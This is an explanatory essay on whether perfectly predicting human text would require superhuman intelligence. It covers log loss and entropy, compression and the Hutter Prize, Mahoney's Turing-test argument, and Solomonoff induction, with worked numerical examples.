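# Would perfect next-token prediction of human text require superhuman intelligence?

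## The question and the basics of next-token prediction

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers of large models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first train the program on a huge amount of writing from the web and books. The program repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process compares each prediction with what the author wrote and adjusts the program. Chatbots go through more training afterwards, but most of their knowledge of language and the world comes from this first stage.

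People wrote nearly all of that text, which raises the question of whether a system trained only to predict it could ever need more than human intelligence. One argument that it could not is that a perfect imitator of people would be exactly as good as people and would have nothing left to learn. The podcaster Patel put this to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in the March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever agreed that it looks that way on the surface, but then disputed it.

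The dispute continues. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reported that Silver sees language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect much more progress from such models. The two camps may be answering different questions, but we need a few definitions to tell.

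### Scoring a prediction

A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Developers split words up because a vocabulary of small pieces lets one model handle every human language, along with formulae and computer code (Arora and Goyal, 2023, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*). GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, which are called the context. Its prediction is a probability distribution, a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary, all adding up to 1.

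In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The usual penalty for such a prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. If it is "your", the loss is 2.74 bits. The loss would be about 10 bits for a token with a probability of one in a thousand, and infinite for a token with a probability of zero.

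The rest of the phrase takes two more predictions. Given "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.38 bits. Suppose it then gives "fish" a probability of 0.90 (an invented number), which adds 0.15 bits. The total loss for the three tokens is 1.71 bits, an average of 0.57 each. Adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The model's probability for the whole three-token ending is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.305, and −log₂ 0.305 is again 1.71. A model with a low total loss therefore gave the entire text a high probability.

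Researchers often report perplexity instead, which Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, define as 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. It expresses the model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, which here is 2^0.57, or about 1.5. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text differently, because the number of tokens affects the result. If "fish" were split into two tokens and the probability of the whole phrase stayed the same, the total loss of 1.71 bits would be spread over four tokens, and the perplexity would fall to 1.35 even though the prediction was no better.

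Training uses the loss to change the model. For each token in the vocabulary, the model first computes a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the true next token was "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44. Based on the slope of the loss, training pushes the score of "all" up with a strength of 0.56, the difference between 1 and 0.44, and pushes the scores of "the", "your" and "that" down with strengths of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, affects the loss, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. At the next position, the model again receives the author's actual words as context, regardless of what it predicted before. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct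 next tokens.

The model's score depends only on how much probability it gave to the token the author used, not on whether the text is true or well reasoned.

### The part of the loss that no predictor can remove

A model can do everything right and still lose bits, because writers often have more than one reasonable way to go on. The lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach against a given probability distribution is that distribution's entropy, also called the irreducible loss. Whatever a model loses beyond it is the excess loss. Write p(w) for the true probability of a token w and q(w) for the model's probability. Since log 1/q(w) equals log 1/p(w) plus log p(w)/q(w), averaging over the tokens that writers actually produce gives

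average loss = entropy + excess loss

where the entropy is the average of log 1/p(w) and the excess is the average of log p(w)/q(w). Mathematicians know the excess term as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Take an invented case with two words. After "I take my coffee with", three writers in four put "milk" and the fourth puts "sugar". The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Three different models would fare like this:

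| Model's probability for "milk" | For "sugar" | Average loss (bits) | Entropy | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.136 | 0.811 | 0.325 |

The overconfident model in the bottom row correctly identifies the most likely option but still scores worse than a coin flip. It would tie with the perfect model if we only counted how often each model's top choice was correct. Log loss also depends on how confident the model is, and it is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities.

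Arora and Goyal give an example in which the loss divides quite differently between entropy and excess. They borrow a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models of around 2016 gave roughly equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators. Their loss was 1 bit, the same as for the even split over milk and sugar, but here all of it is excess and comes from the models' failure to understand the sentence.

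The two even splits look identical in a log of losses. Arora and Goyal say that nobody can compute the excess from the corpus alone, because that requires knowing the entropy, and they see no way to find the entropy without asking people. Estimates of the entropy of real text exist, but they disagree widely. The entropy also depends on the context. If the previous sentence mentions a dairy allergy, "sugar" becomes more likely and much of the uncertainty about the coffee disappears.

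For a fixed text source and amount of context, however, the entropy is constant. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls it strictly a property of the data. Training can therefore lower the average loss only by reducing the excess, which is why *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) can treat minimizing the expected loss and minimizing the divergence from the training distribution as equivalent.

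### Predicting, sampling and the systems people use

The model only gives probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, gets a new distribution from the model and draws again. This is called sampling, and developers can do it in several ways, none of which the training loss measures. Always taking the most probable token gives repetitive prose, according to Jurafsky and Martin, while drawing strictly by the probabilities lets in too many odd, unlikely words. A common compromise is to make likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely before drawing. At one setting, this raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

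Good prediction does not guarantee good writing at length, either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the model being trained to continue genuine text by one token at a time, but having to continue its own output during generation. Errors therefore accumulate, and the text tends to become more random as it grows. The paper quotes a theoretical bound under which the entropy of the output at step t can differ from the model's log loss by as much as ε + √(εt), where ε is the model's divergence from the true distribution. That gap can widen with every step, even when ε is small.

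A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Commercial chatbots usually go through two more stages of training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. In the first, instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same log loss on a collection of requests and suitable responses. They then collect judgments, usually from people, about which of two responses is better, and train the model to produce the preferred kind. This second stage often uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. In the version Sutskever described to Patel, developers use human feedback to train a reward function, then train the model on its own output, scored by that function.

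Training with a reward can favour answers that no person ever wrote, so an impressive result from a deployed system is weak evidence about what text prediction achieves on its own. A chatbot's refusals and hedges are equally weak evidence about what its base model could have predicted.

The phrase "next-token predictor" also doesn't specify how a model makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproduction but produced brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. The essay describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the model represents its position in the line as a helix-like curve in six dimensions and rotates such curves to make comparisons. This is very different from looking up which token usually follows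 which. It shows that we can't infer a model's method from its task alone, though not that the method amounts to intelligence.

### Four claims and three meanings of "superhuman"

Arguments about the puzzle tend to run four claims together:

1. The task has no human ceiling: a predictor can keep improving past the level of any person.
2. Perfect performance would need superhuman intelligence.
3. Actual training moves models toward such performance.
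4. The trained model will then produce superhuman work when someone asks for it.

None of these follows from the one before it. A predictor might outscore every person just by counting more accurately which words follow which, and few people would call that greater intelligence. So the possibility of scoring above humans does not by itself show that perfect prediction requires superhuman intelligence.

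A demanding training task also doesn't guarantee a capable model. If an exam includes questions that nobody alive can answer, full marks would be superhuman, but that doesn't determine how well any particular candidate will do. Arora and Goyal do find grounds for expecting progress in the scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of models of different sizes. On their reading, ten times the data and ten times the weights cut the excess loss (the loss above the fitted curve's floor) roughly in half. But they equate that floor with the entropy of language by assuming that a model of unlimited size, with unlimited data, would learn the distribution perfectly. The excess loss is also an average, so it can fall because of minor improvements, such as better guesses at the spelling of rare surnames.

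A model that predicts text well may still do a task badly. If it predicts beginners and experts equally well and is given the first half of a beginner's essay, it will continue the essay as a beginner would. That continuation is the correct prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants an expert's essay.

People can accept some of these claims and doubt others without contradiction. For example, someone can believe that human ability doesn't limit how well a model can predict text, and still think there are better ways to reach superintelligence. The Decoder reports that Sutskever later founded the company Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond large language models.

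The word "superhuman" can also cause confusion, because some researchers use it for prediction alone. Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models beat people at next-token prediction and called those models superhuman at it, though they noted that models were not then considered to have surpassed people at answering questions or writing code. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) uses the word in much the same way, and treats the superiority as a defect when the goal is to model human readers. Ordinary training rewards only the word that actually occurred, so the models' predictions are sharper than a reader's. One remedy the paper suggests is to make models unlearn facts that most readers would not know.

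That remedy points to breadth as another meaning of "superhuman". No single person has read the tax codes, the chemistry journals and the Finnish gardening forums, and a model that has learned from all of them could know more than anyone alive while still falling short of the specialists in each field. The remaining meaning is solving problems better than the best people can, which is what most people have in mind when they worry or get excited. The Decoder goes further and describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every meaningful way.

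The second claim depends heavily on what "superhuman" means. If it means better than people at prediction, then perfect performance requires it, since small models already outscore people and are not perfect. If it means better at solving problems, the claim depends on whether human writing contains tokens that nobody could predict well without solving a problem that the best human minds have failed to solve.

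## How text prediction came to be called AI-complete

The older, more modest claim about text prediction was that a machine that could predict text as well as people do would be as intelligent as people. The measure of human prediction came from an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is, but no machine of the time could predict it well enough to measure this, so he had people guess a passage one letter at a time. He used the number of guesses they needed to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. People were suited to the task because anyone who speaks a language has learned a great deal about its statistics, even if they can't state any of it.

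Shannon also pointed out that the guess counts could replace the passage. Suppose the guesser had an identical twin who always made the same guesses in the same order. If the guesser needed one guess for the first letter, one for the second and three for the third, the twin could recover all three letters from the numbers 1, 1, 3. Most of the counts are 1, so the list can be stored in less space than the letters. No such twins exist, but two copies of a computer program can make identical guesses.

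Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, a family in which a fast method for any one problem would give a fast method for all the others. The analogy is loose because computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate other problems into it, and nobody has a formal definition of "the problems of AI" that would allow such a proof. Calling a task AI-complete is a conjecture that solving it requires general, human-level intelligence rather than a specialised trick.

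### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Lossless compression shortens a file in a way that lets a program recover the original exactly. Arithmetic coding does this by using a predictor to turn a whole text into a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a sentence begins "The parcel arrived on", and the predictor gives "Monday" a probability of 1/2 and "Tuesday" and "Friday" 1/4 each. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so "Monday" gets 0 to 0.5, "Tuesday" gets 0.5 to 0.75 and "Friday" gets the rest. The actual word is "Tuesday", so the sender keeps 0.5 to 0.75 and divides that range for the next word. If the predictor now gives "morning" and "afternoon" 1/2 each and the word is "afternoon", the sender keeps the upper half, 0.625 to 0.75. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, so the sender transmits the digits 101.

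The receiver runs the same predictor on the same opening words and gets the same division. Since 0.625 falls in the part for "Tuesday", the receiver writes down "Tuesday", gets the next set of probabilities from the predictor and finds "afternoon" in the same way.

The message took three bits, which is exactly the predictor's total log loss, with 2 bits for "Tuesday" and 1 bit for "afternoon". If the predictor had given "Tuesday" a probability of 1/2, the message would have been one bit shorter. Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2, but rounding adds only about one bit to the entire text, however long it is.

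A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it stores a text in n bits, it has in effect given that text a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. To predict the next word, we can append each candidate to the text, compress the results and see which file is smallest. Compressed size therefore measures log loss, provided that the receiver already has the predictor.

### Mahoney's argument

The one-page paper *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed compression as an alternative to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Filling in the blank in "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?" A compression score is also a number that anyone can check.

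Mahoney tried seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The best needed 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character, well above the upper bound of 1.3 that experiments with human guessers had set for English. He also scrambled the text by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words. Because the swaps were reversible, they left the amount of information unchanged, and a program that ignored order would have compressed the scrambled text just as well. Scrambling worsened the results of the better compressors more, which suggests that they had been using grammar and, to a small extent, meaning.

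The full argument is in Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which was online by 2006. It describes text compression as "AI-hard", by which Mahoney means that solving it would be equivalent to solving every other problem of reading and writing language. The reasoning goes like this:

1. What people say and write follows some probability distribution P, which covers every possible string of text, including every possible conversation.
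2. Suppose a machine can compute P for any string. Let q be a conversation so far, ending in a question from the judge, and let a be a possible answer. The machine can then compute P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q), the probability that a person would give that answer at that point.
3. The machine picks its answer at random according to those probabilities. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on.
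4. An ideal compressor needs exactly this P, because any other distribution produces longer files on average. Ideal compression would therefore be enough to pass the Turing test.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose that a conversation has an 8 in a trillion probability of starting with "What colour are roses?" and a 6 in a trillion probability of starting with that question followed by "Red". The machine should then answer "Red" with probability 6/8, or three times in four. Because q includes everything said earlier, the answers also stay consistent. If the machine has already said it is a nurse from Leeds, the formula makes it answer as someone who had said that would.

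Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P and that the judge notices any departure from it. He argues that dropping either assumption only helps the machine, because judges expect people to differ from one another, and a judge who overlooks an odd answer won't penalise it.

People are intelligent yet terrible at compressing text, which is an obvious objection to the argument. Mahoney replies that people do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". But they can't produce exactly the same probabilities twice, as computers can, because brains are noisy and no two are alike. If the probabilities used for decompression differ even slightly from those used for compression, the text comes out wrong. This explains why a poor human compression score doesn't count against the argument, but ranking two phrases is much easier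 than knowing the exact probability of each.

### How far the argument reaches

Even if every step of this argument holds, the resulting machine is indistinguishable from people and no better than they are. Showing that it would be superhuman would take a separate argument. If a judge asks it to multiply two seven-digit numbers in its head, it will get the answer wrong as often as people do, because P, the distribution of human responses, includes those wrong answers. In a 1999 paper, Mahoney stated the goal of AI as a machine whose distribution of responses equals the human one.

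The machine also needs the right probabilities for conversations nobody has had, since a judge can ask anything. A good average score on a body of text doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one question in a thousand is of a kind that adds 10 bits to a model's loss. The average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per question, but a judge who happens to ask that kind of question could expose the machine immediately. Mahoney, who recognized part of this problem, limited his test file to one gigabyte, roughly the amount of language a person processes in a lifetime. One reason was that a program with far more text could estimate probabilities by counting phrases instead of learning rules that extend to new sentences.

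The argument doesn't account for how much computation P requires. Mahoney relies on a theorem of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who proved that the best strategy for an agent in an unknown environment is to assume that the shortest program consistent with its observations controls that environment. No algorithm can find this program in general. Hutter's restricted version has a solution, but it takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ, where t and l limit the environment's running time and memory, so each extra bit of memory doubles the time. Mahoney argues that the problem must be feasible for text because human brains model language. He says that people must implicitly know P because their own speech follows it. But a die lands on six a sixth of the time without computing any probabilities, and a writer can likewise produce sentences at certain frequencies without being able to calculate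 them. The existence of writers shows that sampling from P is feasible, but computing P could be much harder.

### The Hutter Prize

In 2005, the programmer James Bowery suggested a prize for compressing Wikipedia, and Hutter funded it. The contest opened in August 2006 with a 100-megabyte file and a €50,000 fund. Since 2020 it has used the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, with a €500,000 fund. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and each percent of improvement earns €5,000. Bowery (2024) remarks in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* that the winners had been predicting the next token since 2006, long before it was fashionable.

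Early text compression records show how misleading a threshold for human performance can be. In July 2007, Baldrson's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, posted on the news site Slashdot, announced that the new record of 1.319 bits per character was almost at human performance, by which he meant the top of Shannon's range. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the record that crossed this threshold in 2009, at 1.278. The program was a file compressor that could not hold a conversation, and it ran in about nine hours with under a gigabyte of memory. The threshold also came from different material. Shannon's subjects guessed ordinary prose in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, while the Wikipedia file is full of markup, links and capital letters, and Mahoney acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people predict it.

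The largest award so far, €37,300, went to Vladimir Ivanov, whose July 2026 entry reduced the gigabyte to 100,424,672 bytes, or 0.80 bits per byte. It beat a five-day-old record by about 7.5%. Not all such progress comes from a better grasp of language. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) describes the best solutions as simple machine learning plus clever engineering. The modifications it lists for the 2024 winner include reordering the Wikipedia articles, which helps compress this file but wouldn't help predict other text, such as a newspaper.

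The Hutter Prize rules also exclude modern language models. A program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and must finish in about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' test laptop. It can't use any outside data. The decompressor counts towards the total size, because otherwise an entrant could store a copy of Wikipedia inside it.

According to *Nacrith* (2026), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, with arithmetic coding to compress the same Wikipedia text to 0.664 bits per byte, which would reduce the gigabyte to 83 megabytes. But the receiver also needs Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than the original file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if a model is one terabyte larger than its rival but saves 0.01 bits per byte of input, it must compress 800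 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

Chinchilla's score is also an imperfect measure of prediction. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) notes that the experiment split the text into 2,048-byte pieces, which made the task harder because the model began each piece without the preceding text. But Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, so the model may have memorized some passages.

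A compressor can use a neural network without including its full weights by starting almost from scratch and training the network on each stretch of text just after encoding it. The decompressor repeats the same training as it recovers the text. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* describes a program of this kind, tufazip, which reached 105.39 megabytes in 2026 but needed two Nvidia B200 processors for about a week. Its developer also tried a larger pre-trained starter network, which predicted the text better and cut the encoded part to 99.17 megabytes, but the extra weights made the total bigger. A dozen programs that combine a neural network with hand-built models did better than tufazip on Mahoney's public benchmark, which uses the same file without the prize's limits. One of them, cmix-neif 2.0, reached 89.35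 megabytes in November 2026.

| Program | Size of the gigabyte after compression | Bits per byte | Model included in the size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common file compressor | 322.6 MB | 2.58 | Yes |
| tufazip | 105.4 MB | 0.84 | Yes |
| fx2-cmix-T (Ivanov's prize entry) | 100.4 MB | 0.80 | Yes |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.4 MB | 0.71 | Yes |
| Chinchilla 70B | 83.0 MB | 0.66 | No, about 140 GB extra |

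So the prize rewards the shortest complete description of a single one-gigabyte file, including whatever knowledge the program needs to read it. This goal is coherent, but it penalises a model for containing knowledge of chemistry, Finnish and case law that the file barely covers. The record doesn't measure how well the best available predictor performs. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* says that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

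### From human level to no ceiling

Mainstream researchers also had doubts about prediction as a route to intelligence. Ronan Collobert and colleagues, in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011), observed that only about 0.2 bits per character separated human guessers from simple programs that count short sequences of letters. They were sceptical that a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world from so small a difference, because the most frequent phrases largely determine the average loss, while rare but correct sentences matter just as much for learning syntax. Measuring such small improvements might also take impossibly large amounts of text. They trained their network on the easier task of scoring a real snippet of text above the same snippet with its middle word replaced at random.

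The GPT models made the final small reductions in loss look more valuable. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gave an argument close to Mahoney's in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. Some web pages contain a French sentence followed by its English translation, so a predictor with the lowest possible loss on all text would also have the lowest possible loss on translations. Both arguments are about an ideal predictor, and GPT-2 itself translated poorly. GPT-3, released in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. That year Gwern Branwen argued in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the final reductions in loss would require real reasoning.

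Mahoney far underestimated how much training text solving AI would take. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page from his doctoral years, he put the amount between 100 million and 10 billion characters. Few people thought GPT-3 had solved AI, though it trained on about 300 billion tokens, or over a trillion characters.

Until then, the goal had been to match human performance. Mahoney wrote that building a language model would be a solved problem once a program could compress his file as well as a human can predict it. That standard became hard to defend in 2022, when Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models outscored people at next-token prediction. In September of that year the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, which described a language model as simulating the processes that produce text rather than as playing one particular author. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs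 are Predictors, not Imitators* followed in April 2023, a few weeks after Sutskever's interview with Patel, and argued that predicting people's words can take more intelligence than those people have. The difference between producing text and computing its probabilities, which Mahoney had passed over, had become the main reason to think that human ability is not the upper limit for the task.

### What the Turing test results do to the label

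Mahoney used the Turing test as the measure of success, and language models have now passed a version of it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports two preregistered experiments, one with 126 undergraduates and one with 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time.

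GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time when instructed to play a slangy, introverted young adult, and 36% without that persona. Its weights were the same both times, so the difference did not come from how much it knew. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 won 56% with the same persona, which was not significantly different from chance. GPT-4o won 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The three language models were also chatbots with further training rather than base models, and a five-minute chat with a stranger is a lenient test.

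A win rate of 73% is odd because a perfect copy of human behaviour would score 50%. Mahoney had allowed for this in 1999 with a formula in which the machine wins when its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the person's do. In the coffee example, if the judge knows that three people in four say milk, a real person's answer carries an average surprise of 0.811 bits, while the answer of a machine that always says milk carries only 0.415. The machine therefore seems more typically human than a person does. As a predictor, the same machine would incur an infinite loss the first time someone said sugar. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.5 won in this way, but the example proves that successful imitation doesn't require accurate probabilities. Mahoney concluded in his paper that optimal compression is the harder problem.

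The label "AI-complete" is therefore hard to apply to text prediction. If it means that a system must be able to solve every other problem in AI to predict text well enough to pass for a person, then LLaMa 3.1 should have had that ability, and hardly anyone believes that it did. If it means that outscoring people at prediction requires general intelligence, the small models of 2022 are a counterexample. Machine translation was also once a standard example of an AI-complete problem. It has since been solved, but it is still unclear whether translation needed less than general intelligence or whether language models have more of it than their critics allow.

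The label "AI-complete" is easiest to defend for exact prediction, because a machine that could compute P for every conversation would pass a Turing test of any length with any judge, which no existing model can do. But Mahoney's argument doesn't show that human-level intelligence would be enough to build or run such a machine. Whether it would be enough depends on what information we give a perfect predictor and how much computation we let it use.

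## What "perfect" prediction can mean

The word "perfect" could describe at least four predictors, which differ in what they know and how much they can compute:

- The omniscient predictor gives probability 1 to whichever token in fact comes next, so its loss is always zero.
- The Bayes-optimal predictor knows the distribution that the text comes from and can compute without limit. It gives the correct probabilities for the available context, so its average loss equals the entropy.
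- The ideal learner can also compute without limit, but nobody has told it the distribution. It starts with a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible explanations of the text, and learns the rest from the training data.
- The best efficient predictor has the lowest average loss of all predictors that run on a feasible amount of computation.

Suppose a reference book contains the three lines below, all correct, and a predictor has to fill in the blanks. The 617-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about equal length. The table gives each predictor's loss in bits.

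| Line | Omniscient | Bayes-optimal | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fair coin landed on ___" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "7 × 8 = ___" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The smaller prime factor of [617-digit number] is ___" | 0 | 0 | about 500 |

Thinking harder doesn't help predict the coin toss. The omniscient predictor avoids the loss only because it already knows the result, and a machine that stored a copy of the book could do the same without any intelligence.

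The long number, however, completely determines its prime factor. The Bayes-optimal predictor can try every smaller number until one divides the long number exactly. An efficient predictor can't run that long, and no known method would factor a number of this size on today's computers, so it has to guess at a factor about 1,000 binary digits long. It loses only about half that many bits, because the second half of the factor can be calculated quickly from the first, as Don Coppersmith showed in 1996. The loss would shrink further if someone invented a faster way to factor, and nobody has proved that this is impossible.

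So whether perfect prediction takes superhuman intelligence depends on the predictor. The omniscient predictor needs foreknowledge. The Bayes-optimal predictor does things no person could do, but it can do them by trying every possibility, a method a child could follow given enough time. The efficient predictor fails to find the factor, just as people do. It would need superhuman intelligence only if a better reasoner could, with a feasible amount of computation, predict text that people can't predict well.

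### Choosing a distribution

The Bayes-optimal standard requires a distribution, and it isn't obvious which distribution the internet came from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Shannon's theory information comes only from random variables, so a fixed text has no entropy of its own. Unlike a coin toss, the original writing of a particular 2009 blog post can't be repeated, so to give the post's next word a probability, we have to decide what would count as a repetition.

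The text to be predicted could be a random passage from the existing internet. Most stretches of a few dozen words occur there only once, apart from copies and quotations, so the preceding words nearly always determine the next token and the entropy is close to zero. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this distribution has memorized the internet. The text could instead be new writing by the same sorts of people in the same sorts of circumstances. Researchers approximate this by testing a model on documents kept out of its training data. The correct probabilities still depend on which documents they collect. For example, the correct probability of "planet" after "Mercury is a" is higher in a collection with more astronomy than in one with more chemistry.

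The entropy also depends on what information we give the predictor. In the coffee example, three writers in four put "milk" and the fourth puts "sugar". Suppose two towns both produce these proportions. In Northtown, three-quarters of the residents always take milk and the rest always take sugar. In Southtown, every resident takes milk three days in four. If the predictor has only the sentence, the entropy is 0.811 bits in both towns. If we also give it the writer's name and past habits, the entropy falls to zero in Northtown but doesn't change in Southtown. If we give it the exact state of the writer's brain, the entropy might fall to zero in Southtown too.

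Extra information can never raise the entropy on average. The more information about the world the Bayes-optimal predictor has, the closer it comes to the omniscient one. Even for the coin, a predictor given its speed and spin might be able to calculate how it will land. A language model's task determines what information it gets, which is normally only the preceding tokens. The writer's identity and state of mind are then latent variables, which the model can only infer from the text.

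### The ideal learner

The ideal learner avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't need to know a true distribution in advance. Ray Solomonoff described the best-known version, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the text, including programs that work partly by chance. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the prior using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with fair coin flips as its input. The prior probability of a text is the chance that the computer's output begins with that text. The flips produce a particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. As each token arrives, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that token. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

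Suppose, for example, that the learner considers only two programs. A 7-bit program produces fair coin tosses and a 10-bit program always prints 0. The coin program starts with eight times the weight of the all-zeros program. Every 0 that appears halves the coin program's weight, so the two have equal weight after three 0s. After ten, the all-zeros program has 128 times the weight of the coin program, and the learner gives another 0 a probability of 0.996.

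*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the main guarantee for predictors of this kind. The learner's probability for a text is a weighted sum over all the programs, so it is at least any one program's weight times that program's probability for the text. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the program's by at most −log₂ of the weight, or roughly the program's length in bits. If a million-bit program predicts the internet very well, the learner's total loss will be at most about a million bits higher, however long the text is. Over a trillion tokens, that is at most about a millionth of a bit per token. The guarantee applies to each individual text, so it holds even though people wrote the internet only once.

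But a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer that runs it. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, credits Solomonoff with a unique and universal choice of prior. Sterkenburg is more sceptical. For any two fixed computers, the difference in average complexity per symbol disappears as the text grows. But for any given text, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing suitable computers. For example, someone could design a computer that prints the whole internet when it receives a single 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) in effect addresses this concern by arguing that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of computer. With trillions of tokens and an ordinary programming language, the choice probably has little effect on the average loss,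 though it could still affect predictions about a subject that only a few pages mention.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each digit is the one to which the program gives the lower probability. A simple program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. So no predictor that a computer can run does well on every sequence that a computer can generate. Human authors don't write to defeat a particular predictor, so this argument doesn't limit how well a program can predict human text.

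Solomonoff induction also doesn't quite match how developers train language models. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that the method is optimal for one continuous sequence but not for a training set of many separate texts, because joining the texts end to end may add information that none of them contained. The paper proposes a layered version for such datasets.

An ideal learner would be vastly superhuman at drawing conclusions from what people have written, but it couldn't answer questions that the writing leaves open. If two theories of a disease fit every published case equally well, it would keep both and weight them by its prior, though a hospital could decide between them with one experiment.

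A predictor can also come close to the lowest possible average loss and still predict rare sources badly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor trained on sequences from a weighted mixture of sources. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture, which uses the context to infer the source, has the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng prove that if another predictor's total loss over a sequence exceeds this minimum by η bits on average, its extra error on a source with weight w can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. Their proof constructs a predictor that is excellent except after a particular rare opening, where it guesses at random for a long time. Few sequences begin that way, so the guessing adds almost nothing to the average loss. Solomonoff's weights halve with each additional bit of complexity in the source, so the possible error doubles.

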